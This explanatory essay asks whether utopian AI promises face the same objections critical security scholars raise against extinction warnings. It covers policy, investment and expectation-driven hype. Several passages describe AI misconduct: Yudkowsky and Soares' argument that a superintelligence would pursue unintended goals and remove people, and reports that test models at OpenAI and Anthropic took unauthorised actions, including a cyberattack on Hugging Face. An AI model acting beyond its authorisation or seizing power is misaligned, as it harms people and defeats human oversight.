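# Are utopian promises about AI as speculative as warnings of extinction?

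## What does it mean to govern by possibility, and what is the objection to it?

People make two kinds of large claim about the future of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The techno-utopian promise is that AI will, for example, end most disease or bring material abundance. The extinction warning is that AI could kill all or nearly all people. Politicians, companies and campaigners use both to argue for policies now, although neither outcome has happened. The warnings have met an objection from critical security studies, a branch of international relations whose scholars distrust governments that act on disasters merely because they are possible. Whether the same objection applies to the promises is a newer question. The objection took shape in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and counter-terrorism is still its clearest example.

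### Probability and possibility

Under possibilistic governance, officials make policy on the ground that an outcome is possible and its stakes are large, without a reliable estimate of its probability. A fire insurer, by contrast, uses past records to find what share of houses of a given kind burn each year, then multiplies that rate by the cost of a fire to set the premium. Ministers can reason about danger in the same way. If an attack would kill 100,000 people and has a one in a hundred chance of happening, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, which they can compare with other dangers and with the cost of prevention.

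The best-known example comes from a White House briefing in November 2001 about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, an interview about his book of the same name. By his account, Vice President Dick Cheney said that the weight of the evidence was not the point, and that if there was even a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida develop a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when it decided what to do.

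The problem with Cheney's rule is that it treats every danger that reaches one percent as certain, so a one percent danger and a sixty percent danger call for the same response. The insurer's arithmetic would also justify a very large effort against a one percent chance of a nuclear attack on a city, but it still takes likelihood into account. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) pointed out that nearly anything has a one percent chance of happening, and that the Bush administration obviously had not treated every such threat as a certainty. Somebody therefore had to choose among the threats on grounds other than likelihood. The magazine concluded that the doctrine gave the administration licence to ignore unwelcome analysis.

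In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), the sociologist Furedi found the same habit well outside counter-terrorism and linked it to the precautionary principle of environmental law. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version of that principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Furedi also quotes an open defender of the habit, the American sociologist Lee Clarke, who argues that nuclear accidents and global warming expose people to worst cases on a scale that calls for thinking in possibilities. Clarke has a point that the critics do not always answer. There is no frequency data for a catastrophe that can happen only once, so a government that waits for such data will act too late.

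### What critical security scholars study

Scholars in critical security studies ask how an issue comes to count as a threat, who makes it one, and what political effects follow. Their central concept, securitisation, comes from the Copenhagen School, a group around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) describes the "grammar" of securitisation, in which a speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a valued object, usually the state, and the threat legitimates exceptional means. A government that treats migration as a labour-market issue argues about visas and budgets, but if it presents migration as a threat to the nation's survival, it can ask for powers that a parliament would ordinarily refuse. The theory concerns the effects of such claims, so calling a claim securitising does not imply that it is false.

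Besides making emergency speeches, officials use particular methods to manage a danger they cannot calculate. Aradau and van Munster (2007) examined these methods in *Governing terrorism through risk*. Insurance had dealt with industrial accidents by identifying a risk, reducing it and spreading its cost. That approach did not work for terrorism as governments came to describe it, because the damage had no upper limit and nobody could know when or where it would occur. Aradau and van Munster argue that governments responded by adding a precautionary layer to the older methods. This layer rests on four ideas: no level of risk is acceptable, planners should assume the worst case, the suspect carries the burden of proof, and the damage would be irreversible.

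Governing by possibility had practical effects on surveillance and detention. Profiling had picked out particular groups, but after the London bombings of July 2005 an official British report found the attackers "unexceptional", and surveillance meant to find unexceptional people has to cover everyone. At Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London, terrorist suspects had to show that they were harmless, instead of the state having to show that they were guilty. According to a newspaper report that Aradau and van Munster cite, part of the evidence in one case was a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels.

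Four years later, in *Politics of Catastrophe* (2011), Aradau and van Munster widened the argument to pandemics and climate change. They treat catastrophe as the limit of what governments can know, and argue that beyond that limit officials rely on conjecture. According to a review in the journal *Society and Space*, investigators assemble a story from details that look insignificant, and look for the possible and the plausible where they would once have wanted the probable and the true. Imagination is part of the method. Science fiction writers have advised the US Department of Homeland Security, and emergency planners stage simulated disasters so that participants can feel an event that has not happened. The reviewer complains that Aradau and van Munster largely leave readers to decide whether governing in this way is wrong.

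The political geographer Louise Amoore studied the companies and software involved in governing by possibility. Amoore (2013), in *The Politics of Possibility*, traces the idea of the "low probability, high consequence" event through risk consulting, commercial logistics and border control. It's Her Factory's *Aesthetics and Horizon in Possibilist/Post-Probabilist Neoliberalisms*, a philosopher's commentary on the book, describes how analysts supplement calculation with guesswork and gut feeling to reach possibilities that are "imaginable, if not strictly calculable". These analysts focus less on single items of data than on the links between them, and flag patterns that look out of place. Amoore calls the results "data derivatives", by analogy with finance, because they are detached from the underlying facts and belong to no identifiable person. Even the least probable link can then become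 a reason to act.

Hobson and Corry extended these ideas to human extinction in a response to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed "existential security" as a policy framework for the survival of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential for a good future. Sears thought that the logic of security would stay the same if humanity replaced the state as the thing to protect. Hobson works inside the field, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Hobson and Corry doubt Sears's claim on several grounds.

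Hobson and Corry argue that the idea of "humanity" is less innocent than it looks, because people have committed violence in its name and powerful states have often decided who belonged to it. They also distinguish a threat, which looms and has a direct causal path to harm, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that might one day make harm possible. Since such conditions are everywhere, security measures against them have no natural stopping point. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make civilisation easy to destroy. They see that line of thought leading to surveillance of the whole planet. They also warn that habits formed in national security ministries may reappear at world scale. They mention AI only in passing, as something the British prime minister had discussed with industry leaders, and they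 leave open whether existential security might produce the collective emergency measures that a real catastrophe would need.

### Six charges

There are several objections to possibilistic governance, and no single author makes them all. Some come from people outside critical security studies, such as Furedi. It helps to separate the objections, because one may apply to a policy when another does not.

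The most basic objection is that the size of the stakes replaces probability. Aradau and van Munster raise it when they describe the rule of zero risk, under which any chance of damage is too much once officials call that damage irreversible. Furedi makes a similar point by quoting the political theorist David Runciman, who wrote that the precautionary principle purports to be a way of weighing risks, yet its users declare some risks not worth weighing. The objection is strong against Cheney but much weaker against someone who estimates the probability, even if the estimate is low, and multiplies it by the stakes. These authors do not settle the harder question of how rough an estimate can be before it is only a possibility with a number attached.

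Critics also complain that nothing could refute the claim. When reporters asked Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in February 2002 for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, he answered that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi notes that Greenpeace researchers used almost the same words about environmental harm in 2006, and argues that Rumsfeld treated the missing evidence as a clue to a hidden threat. An article in E-International Relations likewise describes a security politics in which uncertainty is the motive for acting.

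Rumsfeld's maxim holds for a feeble search but not for a thorough one. Suppose a search would find the weapons, if they exist, with probability *d*, and never reports weapons that aren't there. If it finds nothing, the odds that the weapons exist should be multiplied by 1 − *d*. After a thorough search (*d* = 0.9), the odds fall to a tenth of what they were; after a feeble one, they hardly change. Supporters of the claim can protect it from refutation only by refusing to say in advance what a good search would be, or by treating every empty result as proof of clever hiding.

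Another version of the objection is that urgency cuts debate short. President Bush said of Iraq that America could not wait for "the final proof". The sociologist Ulrich Beck had hoped that uncontrollable risks would push societies towards slow public deliberation. Aradau and van Munster instead saw a "politics of speed", in which decisions about who is dangerous move from courts to administrators. Some emergencies really are urgent, and in those cases the objection has to be about who declares the emergency and whether anyone can review the decision afterwards.

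Authority then passes to the people who imagine the future. Amoore gives the most detailed account, in which people who designed software to combat casino and insurance fraud became a resource for homeland security. Security Praxis's commentary on her book goes further, describing the outsourcing of border systems to consultancies as a private and technical form of sovereignty. Hobson and Corry fear rule by a "global security elite" over humanity as a whole, since whoever defines humanity and its dangers also chooses the remedies.

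The charge that present harms get overlooked has the least support in this literature. Hobson and Corry come closest to supporting it, arguing that talk of one humanity facing one danger glosses over inequalities in who is exposed to extreme risks and who produces them. *How do we prepare for the 'next terrorist attack'?*, a Danish Institute for International Studies notice about later work by Aradau and van Munster, similarly reports that counter-terrorism exercises concentrate on exits, crowds and surveillance, and so play down how attacks emerge and what causes them. Both arguments are about what people overlook, but neither shows that attention or money moved away from people who were already suffering. That stronger form of the charge would need different evidence.

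The final objection is that acting on an imagined future helps to bring it about. The terrorism scholar Jessica Stern, whom Furedi quotes, judged that precaution as applied to Iraq had made the world "more dangerous and more uncertain". That is a weaker claim, since a war can create new dangers without producing the attack its planners feared. *Precaution against Terrorism*, which Stern co-wrote, does not reject worst-case scenarios, but proposes reviewing all the risks a precaution would reduce or increase before it takes effect. This is the most usable advice in the literature, and it brings back the consideration of probability that Cheney had dropped.

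The six charges are objections to a way of deciding. Even if they all hold, they do not make the feared event unlikely, because a government can reach a correct conclusion by a bad method. Critics who treat a bad method as evidence of safety are also mistaken.

### Three senses of "speculative"

Critics of possibilistic governance often call its scenarios speculative, a word that covers three different complaints. It can mean that nothing of the kind has ever happened, that competent people who look at the same evidence give very different probabilities, or that the only way to find out whether a scenario will happen is to wait.

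A danger can be speculative in one of these senses but not in another. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, yet astronomers can track an approaching object, broadly agree on the chance of a collision and correct the figure with each new observation. The danger is speculative only in the sense that it lacks an observed instance. After 2001, people had seen mass-casualty terrorism but could not agree on the odds of another attack. The claim that Iraq held banned weapons in 2003 had no agreed probability either, but it could be tested, and United Nations inspectors were in the country testing it until shortly before the invasion began.

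The charges depend on different senses of "speculative". High stakes can crowd out probability only where there is no agreed probability. The charge that a claim can't be refuted applies only if there is no test, or if someone refuses to accept the test's result. Lack of precedent, which is what people usually mean when they call a scenario science fiction, is a weak objection by itself, since every new event lacks a precedent until it happens. Neither extinction caused by AI nor an AI-made end to most disease has been observed. Whether there is an agreed probability, or a test that could come in time, has to be settled separately for each.

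## What is promised, what is warned of, and what has each been used to justify?

Critics of the promises and of the warnings both tend to respond to cruder versions of the original claims. Several of the best-known texts include conditions that other people omit when they repeat the claims, and their writers ask governments for very different things.

### The promises

The most sweeping promise comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he called AI a "universal problem solver" and wrote that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He thinks economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, technology has to supply the growth, and AI speeds up technology. He then envisions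 a world in which physical goods are as cheap as pencils and the population can grow to 50 billion or more.

Andreessen concludes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the slogans of a campaign against technology. He denies being a utopian but claims that technology leads to material abundance for everyone, which is a techno-utopian promise in the sense used here. He puts no date or probability on it. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was about to appear at Schumer's forum on AI. This is evidence that he had access to Schumer, but not that he influenced any particular decision.

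A year later, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a more careful promise in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He forecasts the five to ten years after such a system exists. For each field, he asks how much extra intelligence would help and what else would hold progress back, such as the speed at which cells grow or the time clinical trials take.

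Amodei thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they first became possible, which suggests to him that a shortage of talent limits progress. If AI raised the rate of discovery tenfold, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He expects this to bring prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease and cures for most mental illness. He thinks it could also cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more and extend the human lifespan to 150 years. He calls these predictions guesses and says he had no rigorous method for making them. He is describing a world in which everything goes right, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

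Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more definite about timing. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s through feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research, the money it earns pays for more data centres, and robots build more robots. With both in abundance, "and good governance", he wrote, people could "theoretically have anything else".

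Altman also says developers should solve the alignment problem before they concentrate on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He describes solving it as guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Anyone who cites his forecast of abundance as a reason to hurry omits that he puts alignment first.

### The warnings

The most widly signed warning is a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced in May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all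 four could sign it, but it also gives no reason to prefer one law over another.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how they think AI would cause human extinction and propose a policy in response. Engineers adjust a very large network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so good behaviour in training does not show that the system has the goals its trainers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a system far more capable than people would pursue whatever goals it had ended up with, take the resources it needed and remove anyone in its way, and that humanity would not get a second try.

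They treat extinction as close to certain if superintelligence is built with roughly today's methods and understanding. They want an international ban, with monitoring of advanced chips and force as a last resort. New Humanist, a British magazine, notes that Yudkowsky has raised the possibility of American airstrikes on rogue data centres if international regulation fails. This warning fits the theory of securitisation better than the others do, because it includes both a threat to survival and exceptional measures to counter it.

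In early September 2026 a warning came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, where he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He expected superhuman systems soon that could hack anything and acquire real power. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but think no one else will act responsibly, so they try to build such systems first. He urged American labs to agree on the pace of development, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

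Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure it operates under, but not fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's most quoted sentence is testimony about what his colleagues believe. Hubinger's reply makes that testimony more credible, but engineers' sincere belief is weak evidence that they are right.

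Amodei makes both kinds of claim. He signed the 2023 statement, according to the post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, and New Humanist reports his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. In his essay on AI's benefits, he writes that most people underestimate both the risks and how radical the upside could be. Altman also makes both kinds of claim. In 2015 he called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The two views are consistent, since a person can think that a technology will probably turn out either very well or very badly.

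In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, the philosopher Sasha Mudd writes that those who want to accelerate AI imagine its benefits in detail, such as cured diseases and cities in space, whereas "loss of control over superintelligence" reaches the public as an abstraction. She draws on Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can build far more than they can imagine. Her contrast holds for the 2023 sentence but is less true of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book includes a long fictional account of one AI's escape and the end of humanity.

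### What governments and investors have done in the name of the promises

The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, opens by promising "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once. It recommends removing federal rules that hinder AI, speeding up permits for data centres, and having agencies consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related funding, but it also recommends that a government centre test the most advanced models for national security risks. The recommendations are not binding, but President Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan was published, including one on data centre permits.

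In December, Trump went further in the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which he justified by saying that American leadership in AI would promote security and "dominance across many domains". According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the order required federal officials to identify state laws that, in the administration's view, impose ideological bias or alter truthful outputs. States that did not comply with a national framework could lose access to federal money, including broadband grants.

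Much of the press reported that the president had blocked state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) rightly disputed this. A president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress can pass a statute that overrides state laws, and the courts decide whether a state law conflicts with a federal one. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

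The administration then turned to Congress, and in March Trump released a framework for national legislation (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), so their draft served both the promises and the warnings.

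Congress had other AI bills besides these two drafts. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens that would regulate AI or help the industry grow. Yet in late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and a court fight over Colorado's law was under way, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The administration had used the promises to argue for overriding state AI laws and to justify threatening states' funding, but it still had no statute that overrode those laws.

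In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would postpone most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission argued that technical standards were not ready and that simpler rules would save businesses money. This promise about costs and competitiveness is far more modest than Andreessen's talk of 50 billion people, so attributing every delay in AI regulation to utopian thinking would overstate the influence of that thinking.

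Private money is on a much larger scale than any of these measures. Xinhua reported in "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth" (November 2026) that the chipmaker Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Anthropic was planning a share listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

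Nvidia's revenue is money that customers have already spent, while a valuation is a guess about future profits. Companies also buy chips to run products that people use today, so not all of the spending depends on hopes of superintelligence. Investors have mixed reasons, and a company's accounts don't show how much of the investment comes from utopian hopes.

### Where £47 billion a year came from

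When it announced its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, the UK government said AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the country. Ministers used the announcement to back faster planning approval for data centres in "AI growth zones" and a twentyfold increase in public computing power.

According to the government's press release, which cites the International Monetary Fund (IMF), AI could raise productivity by "as much as" 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". The release adds that if Britain fully realised these gains, they could be worth "up to" an average of £47 billion each year over a decade. Both figures are upper limits that depend on conditions being met, and neither the figures nor the conditions are given a probability.

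The headline figure is not inflated, given its assumptions. The British economy produces roughly £2.9 trillion a year, and 1.5 percent of that is about £43 billion, which rises towards £47 billion as the economy grows. The figure appears to be the extra output that each year adds. If the gains lasted and compounded, output in the tenth year would be about 16 percent, or more than £400 billion, higher than without AI.

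The weakness of such estimates lies in their assumptions. *Gen-AI*, a January 2024 paper by IMF economists, used a model fitted to the British economy. The gains were largest in the scenario where AI both complements workers strongly and raises productivity widely. A simulation of this kind shows what would follow if its assumptions were true, but not how likely they are to be true.

A finance ministry would normally want an expected value. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Britain had a one-in-five chance of getting the full gain and would otherwise get a fifth of it. The expected benefit would be about £17 billion a year, which might still justify the whole plan but is little more than a third of the published figure. The government published the best case without estimating how likely it was.

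### What the warnings have produced

The warnings led first to new institutions. In 2023 Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It later became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The United States created a similar body. New Humanist notes that neither was created by legislation and that companies may ignore their recommendations, but warns that such bodies could gain power as fear grows. So far they have had expertise and some access to models, but no power to stop a release.

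Binding rules are fewer and narrower. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report very large training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. In California, lobbying by industry groups and by companies including OpenAI helped defeat a 2024 bill on catastrophic harms. The next year, the state adopted a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

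The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. But an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, cited in New Humanist, found that industry pressure had weakened the code of practice that spells out these duties.

Events in 2026 made the warnings much more prominent. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter requested the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a pause. Nolan counts more than 1,300 signatories.

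Both companies also paused some training while they investigated the incidents. Pausing was a sacrifice, unlike signing a statement, but it was temporary. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Because such pledges are voluntary, a company can withdraw them when keeping them becomes expensive.

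In November, Amodei proposed legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. It is fair to ask whether the warnings serve the companies that issue them, but Sacks's objection does not address whether a waiting period would reduce the danger.

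International agreement has been weaker still. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

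### Does political energy gather around catastrophe?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence diverts attention and resources from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. He concludes that in the United States, Britain and the EU "the political energy clusters around future, speculative systems", and cites Biden's order, the British taskforce and the EU's AI Act as evidence.

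Each example supports O'Sullivan less than he suggests. Biden's order was no longer in force when he wrote about it in the present tense. He also says it required firms to show that their models stayed within specified safety limits, but it mainly required developers to submit reports. The British institute does focus on extreme risks, but it advises rather than regulates. The AI Act has one chapter of rules on systemic risk, but mostly concerns present uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. O'Sullivan acknowledges that the Act tries to regulate present harms, yet still cites it as support.

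The fate of state laws in America is a harder case for him. Colorado's 2024 AI act addressed discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, the kind of present harm he wants governments to address. Trump's December order singled out that law for criticism. The administration's stated reason for overriding state laws was American dominance in AI, not fear of extinction, so in this case the threat to protections for people living now came from hope and rivalry.

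O'Sullivan's claim is better supported when it comes to speech. Open letters, summits and resignations over extinction have drawn enormous attention, especially since the summer of 2026, and the Senate's draft power to block models suggests that this attention may yet lead to law. His sentence also refers to future systems in general, and he argues elsewhere in the essay that the same story explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. If "political energy" includes investment in hoped-for systems, that investment supports his claim. If it means that fear of catastrophe has captured policy, as he says at the start of the essay, the record up to December 2026 counts against it. By then the warnings had produced many statements, several advisory bodies and a few binding duties to test and report, while the promises had helped to bring in far more money and to prompt a sustained federal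 effort to stop states from regulating.

### The race with China

Competition with China makes it hard to sort policies into those based on hope and those based on fear. Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals, and the White House titled its plan *Winning the Race*. These writers expect AI to bring wealth and power, so the country that leads gets more of both. But people who fear AI also argue for speed. According to O'Sullivan, they reason that if the careful companies slow down, China will build an uncontrolled system first. Coxon reports the same reasoning at Anthropic, applied to competitors in general.

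Both arguments are used to justify more data centres, faster permits and limits on selling advanced chips to China. A government can win support for these policies from people who expect opposite futures, without saying which future it expects. The fear is often about China rather than extinction. Many officials worry that China will gain a military or economic advantage, which is an ordinary concern for states and has many precedents.

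The argument for racing to build AI out of hope assumes only that AI will be valuable and that being ahead matters. The argument for racing out of fear has to assume much more, because winning is no use if the winner's own system kills everyone. Suppose a careful company would run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it rushed, a careless rival would run a 20 percent risk, and an agreement to go slowly would lower the risk to 4 percent. With these invented numbers, rushing is better than letting the rival win but worse than the agreement, so the argument from fear depends on the belief that no agreement is possible.

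Coxon's disagreement with his former employer is largely about that belief. He thinks incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face have made agreements between American companies more achievable, but he doubts the world is on track to prevent a global race. O'Sullivan argues that talk of an arms race prevents cooperation by making restraint look unpatriotic. If he is right, officials make a deal with China less likely when they say it is impossible.

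## Do the objections to acting on possibility also apply to the promises?

Investors and engineers can make a technology more likely by calling it inevitable, just as officials can make an agreement with China less likely by calling it impossible. Since the early 1990s, researchers in the sociology of expectations have studied how claims about a future technology bring in money and political support before the technology exists. Their work explains how an imagined benefit comes to affect budgets and laws, which lets us test whether the six charges also apply to the promises.

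### From a promise to a policy

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, followed such claims through a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the international race for high-definition television. His central finding is that people convert promises into requirements. At AKZO, expectations about a future product shaped the research agenda and protected the project. Once managers accept that a product is coming, someone has to deliver it, and it is already late to ask whether the product is worth having.

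*Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes a cycle in which a promise gives researchers credibility and time, but eventually they have to show a result. The result may fall far short of the promise, as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round. Audétat also recounts Ulrike Felt's 1993 study of how newspapers in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors. In the United States, where universities needed public support, the press wrote about technological dreams and competition with Japan. Swiss, German and Austrian papers focused more on technical details, even though an important discovery had come from a laboratory in Zurich. The physics was the same everywhere, so the size of the promise probably depended in part on how much scientists needed the money.

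Investors who accept such claims are not necessarily gullible. Beckert (2011) points out in *Imagined Futures* that nobody can calculate the return on something truly new, yet people still have to decide whether to invest. They settle on a picture of the future and act as if it were true. Beckert calls these pictures "fictional expectations", by which he means that they stand in for knowledge nobody has, not that they are lies.

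Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AI. Hype means inflated expectations that draw money, attention and political support to a technology before its results are known. It usually fades within a few years, when the results disappoint. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises so grand and distant that hardly anyone can check them now. His example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. AGI's supporters disagree about what it is, what it will do and when it will arrive, so it can attract investors with very different hopes.

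Belsunces Gonçalves gives much of the credit to venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies that may fail. He says venture capitalists speculate in four ways. They imagine which technologies will create new industries, put money into companies that make no profit, and bet on machines that do not exist yet. They also speculate ethically when they present an investment as a way to protect humanity's future. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, which he calls the largest private funding round a technology start-up had ever completed.

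Governments often back a new technology because other governments have. According to Audétat, after the United States launched its Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, European decision-makers did not know how to respond except by funding nanotechnology too. Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that promises help make a new technology seem necessary. A law that slows the technology then looks like an obstacle to something inevitable.

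Belsunces Gonçalves studied what AI leaders say in public, so he can show how they raise expectations but not how much of the money came in as a result. He also treats AGI as technically unfeasible, but his account does not require this, because people can overpromise about a technology that later works.

### High stakes and vivid pictures

Cheney's one percent rule substituted the size of a threat for its probability. Andreessen does the same with benefits when he promises goods as cheap as pencils and a population of 50 billion without giving any odds. The British government did so more mildly when it published only the best case for AI's contribution to the economy. The objection that stakes replace probability therefore applies to promises as well as warnings. Several people who issue warnings, including Hubinger and Amodei, have at least given rough probabilities of catastrophe, which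 others can dispute.

Venture capitalists have good reason to care more about the size of a possible return than about its odds. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, 19 of them fail, and the last returns $200 million. The fund has doubled its money with a success rate of 5 percent. This works because the fund makes many bets and can lose only its stake on each. A government that rewrites a country's laws because of one promise makes a single bet, and people who never agreed to it may bear the losses.

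How vividly people picture an outcome also affects how likely they think it is. Mudd argues that AI's benefits are easier to picture than the catastrophe. People can imagine one dead child, she writes, but a thousand become a statistic, and nobody can photograph the extinction of humanity. If she is right, this gives an advantage to accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible because they see delay as the greater harm.

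Whatley and Agar (2025), two writers on technological progress, quote the futurist Jane McGonigal, who reports that people who imagine an event in realistic detail come to think it more likely. They also describe what they call "horizon bias", the habit of thinking a technological goal is close because one can see the steps that lead to it. Politicians and scientists have promised a cure for cancer since President Nixon's time, and each new breakthrough still makes it seem near. If Mudd is right about the pictures, people will overrate the promises relative to the warnings even when the evidence for both is equally strong.

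Andreessen thinks the bias runs the other way. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, a16z, published in 2023, he blames the myth of Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films for a fear that he considers irrational. Popular culture does contain many frightening machines, but most of the warnings don't describe a robot with glowing red eyes, and someone who pictures only that may dismiss them because the film is silly. Andreessen's examples therefore don't refute Mudd's claim, although confirming it would take a survey of what people actually imagine.

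### Deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths is the best test of the objection that a claim is unfalsifiable, because he raises the same objection against his opponents. He starts from the premise that AI can remove common causes of death, such as car crashes and pandemics. Slowing AI would then delay these improvements, and people would die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived. He concludes that whoever caused the delay is responsible for those deaths, which he calls a form of murder.

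Part of this argument is sound. Suppose a program detects blood poisoning early, and a regulator delays its release by a year. If trials later show that it prevents 1,000 deaths a year, the delay led to about 1,000 deaths, minus any that the extra checks prevented. We can work this out because the program exists and doctors have measured its effect.

Andreessen, however, is counting deaths that could have been prevented by an AI "that was prevented from existing". Nobody has built that system, so nobody has tested it on patients. To estimate the deaths, he would have to know what the system could have done, when it would have arrived without the rule, how quickly hospitals would have adopted it, and what harm it would have caused. He estimates none of these. He also says that "any" deceleration will cause deaths, a claim that applies equally to a safety test for the largest models and a ban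 on AI in hospitals.

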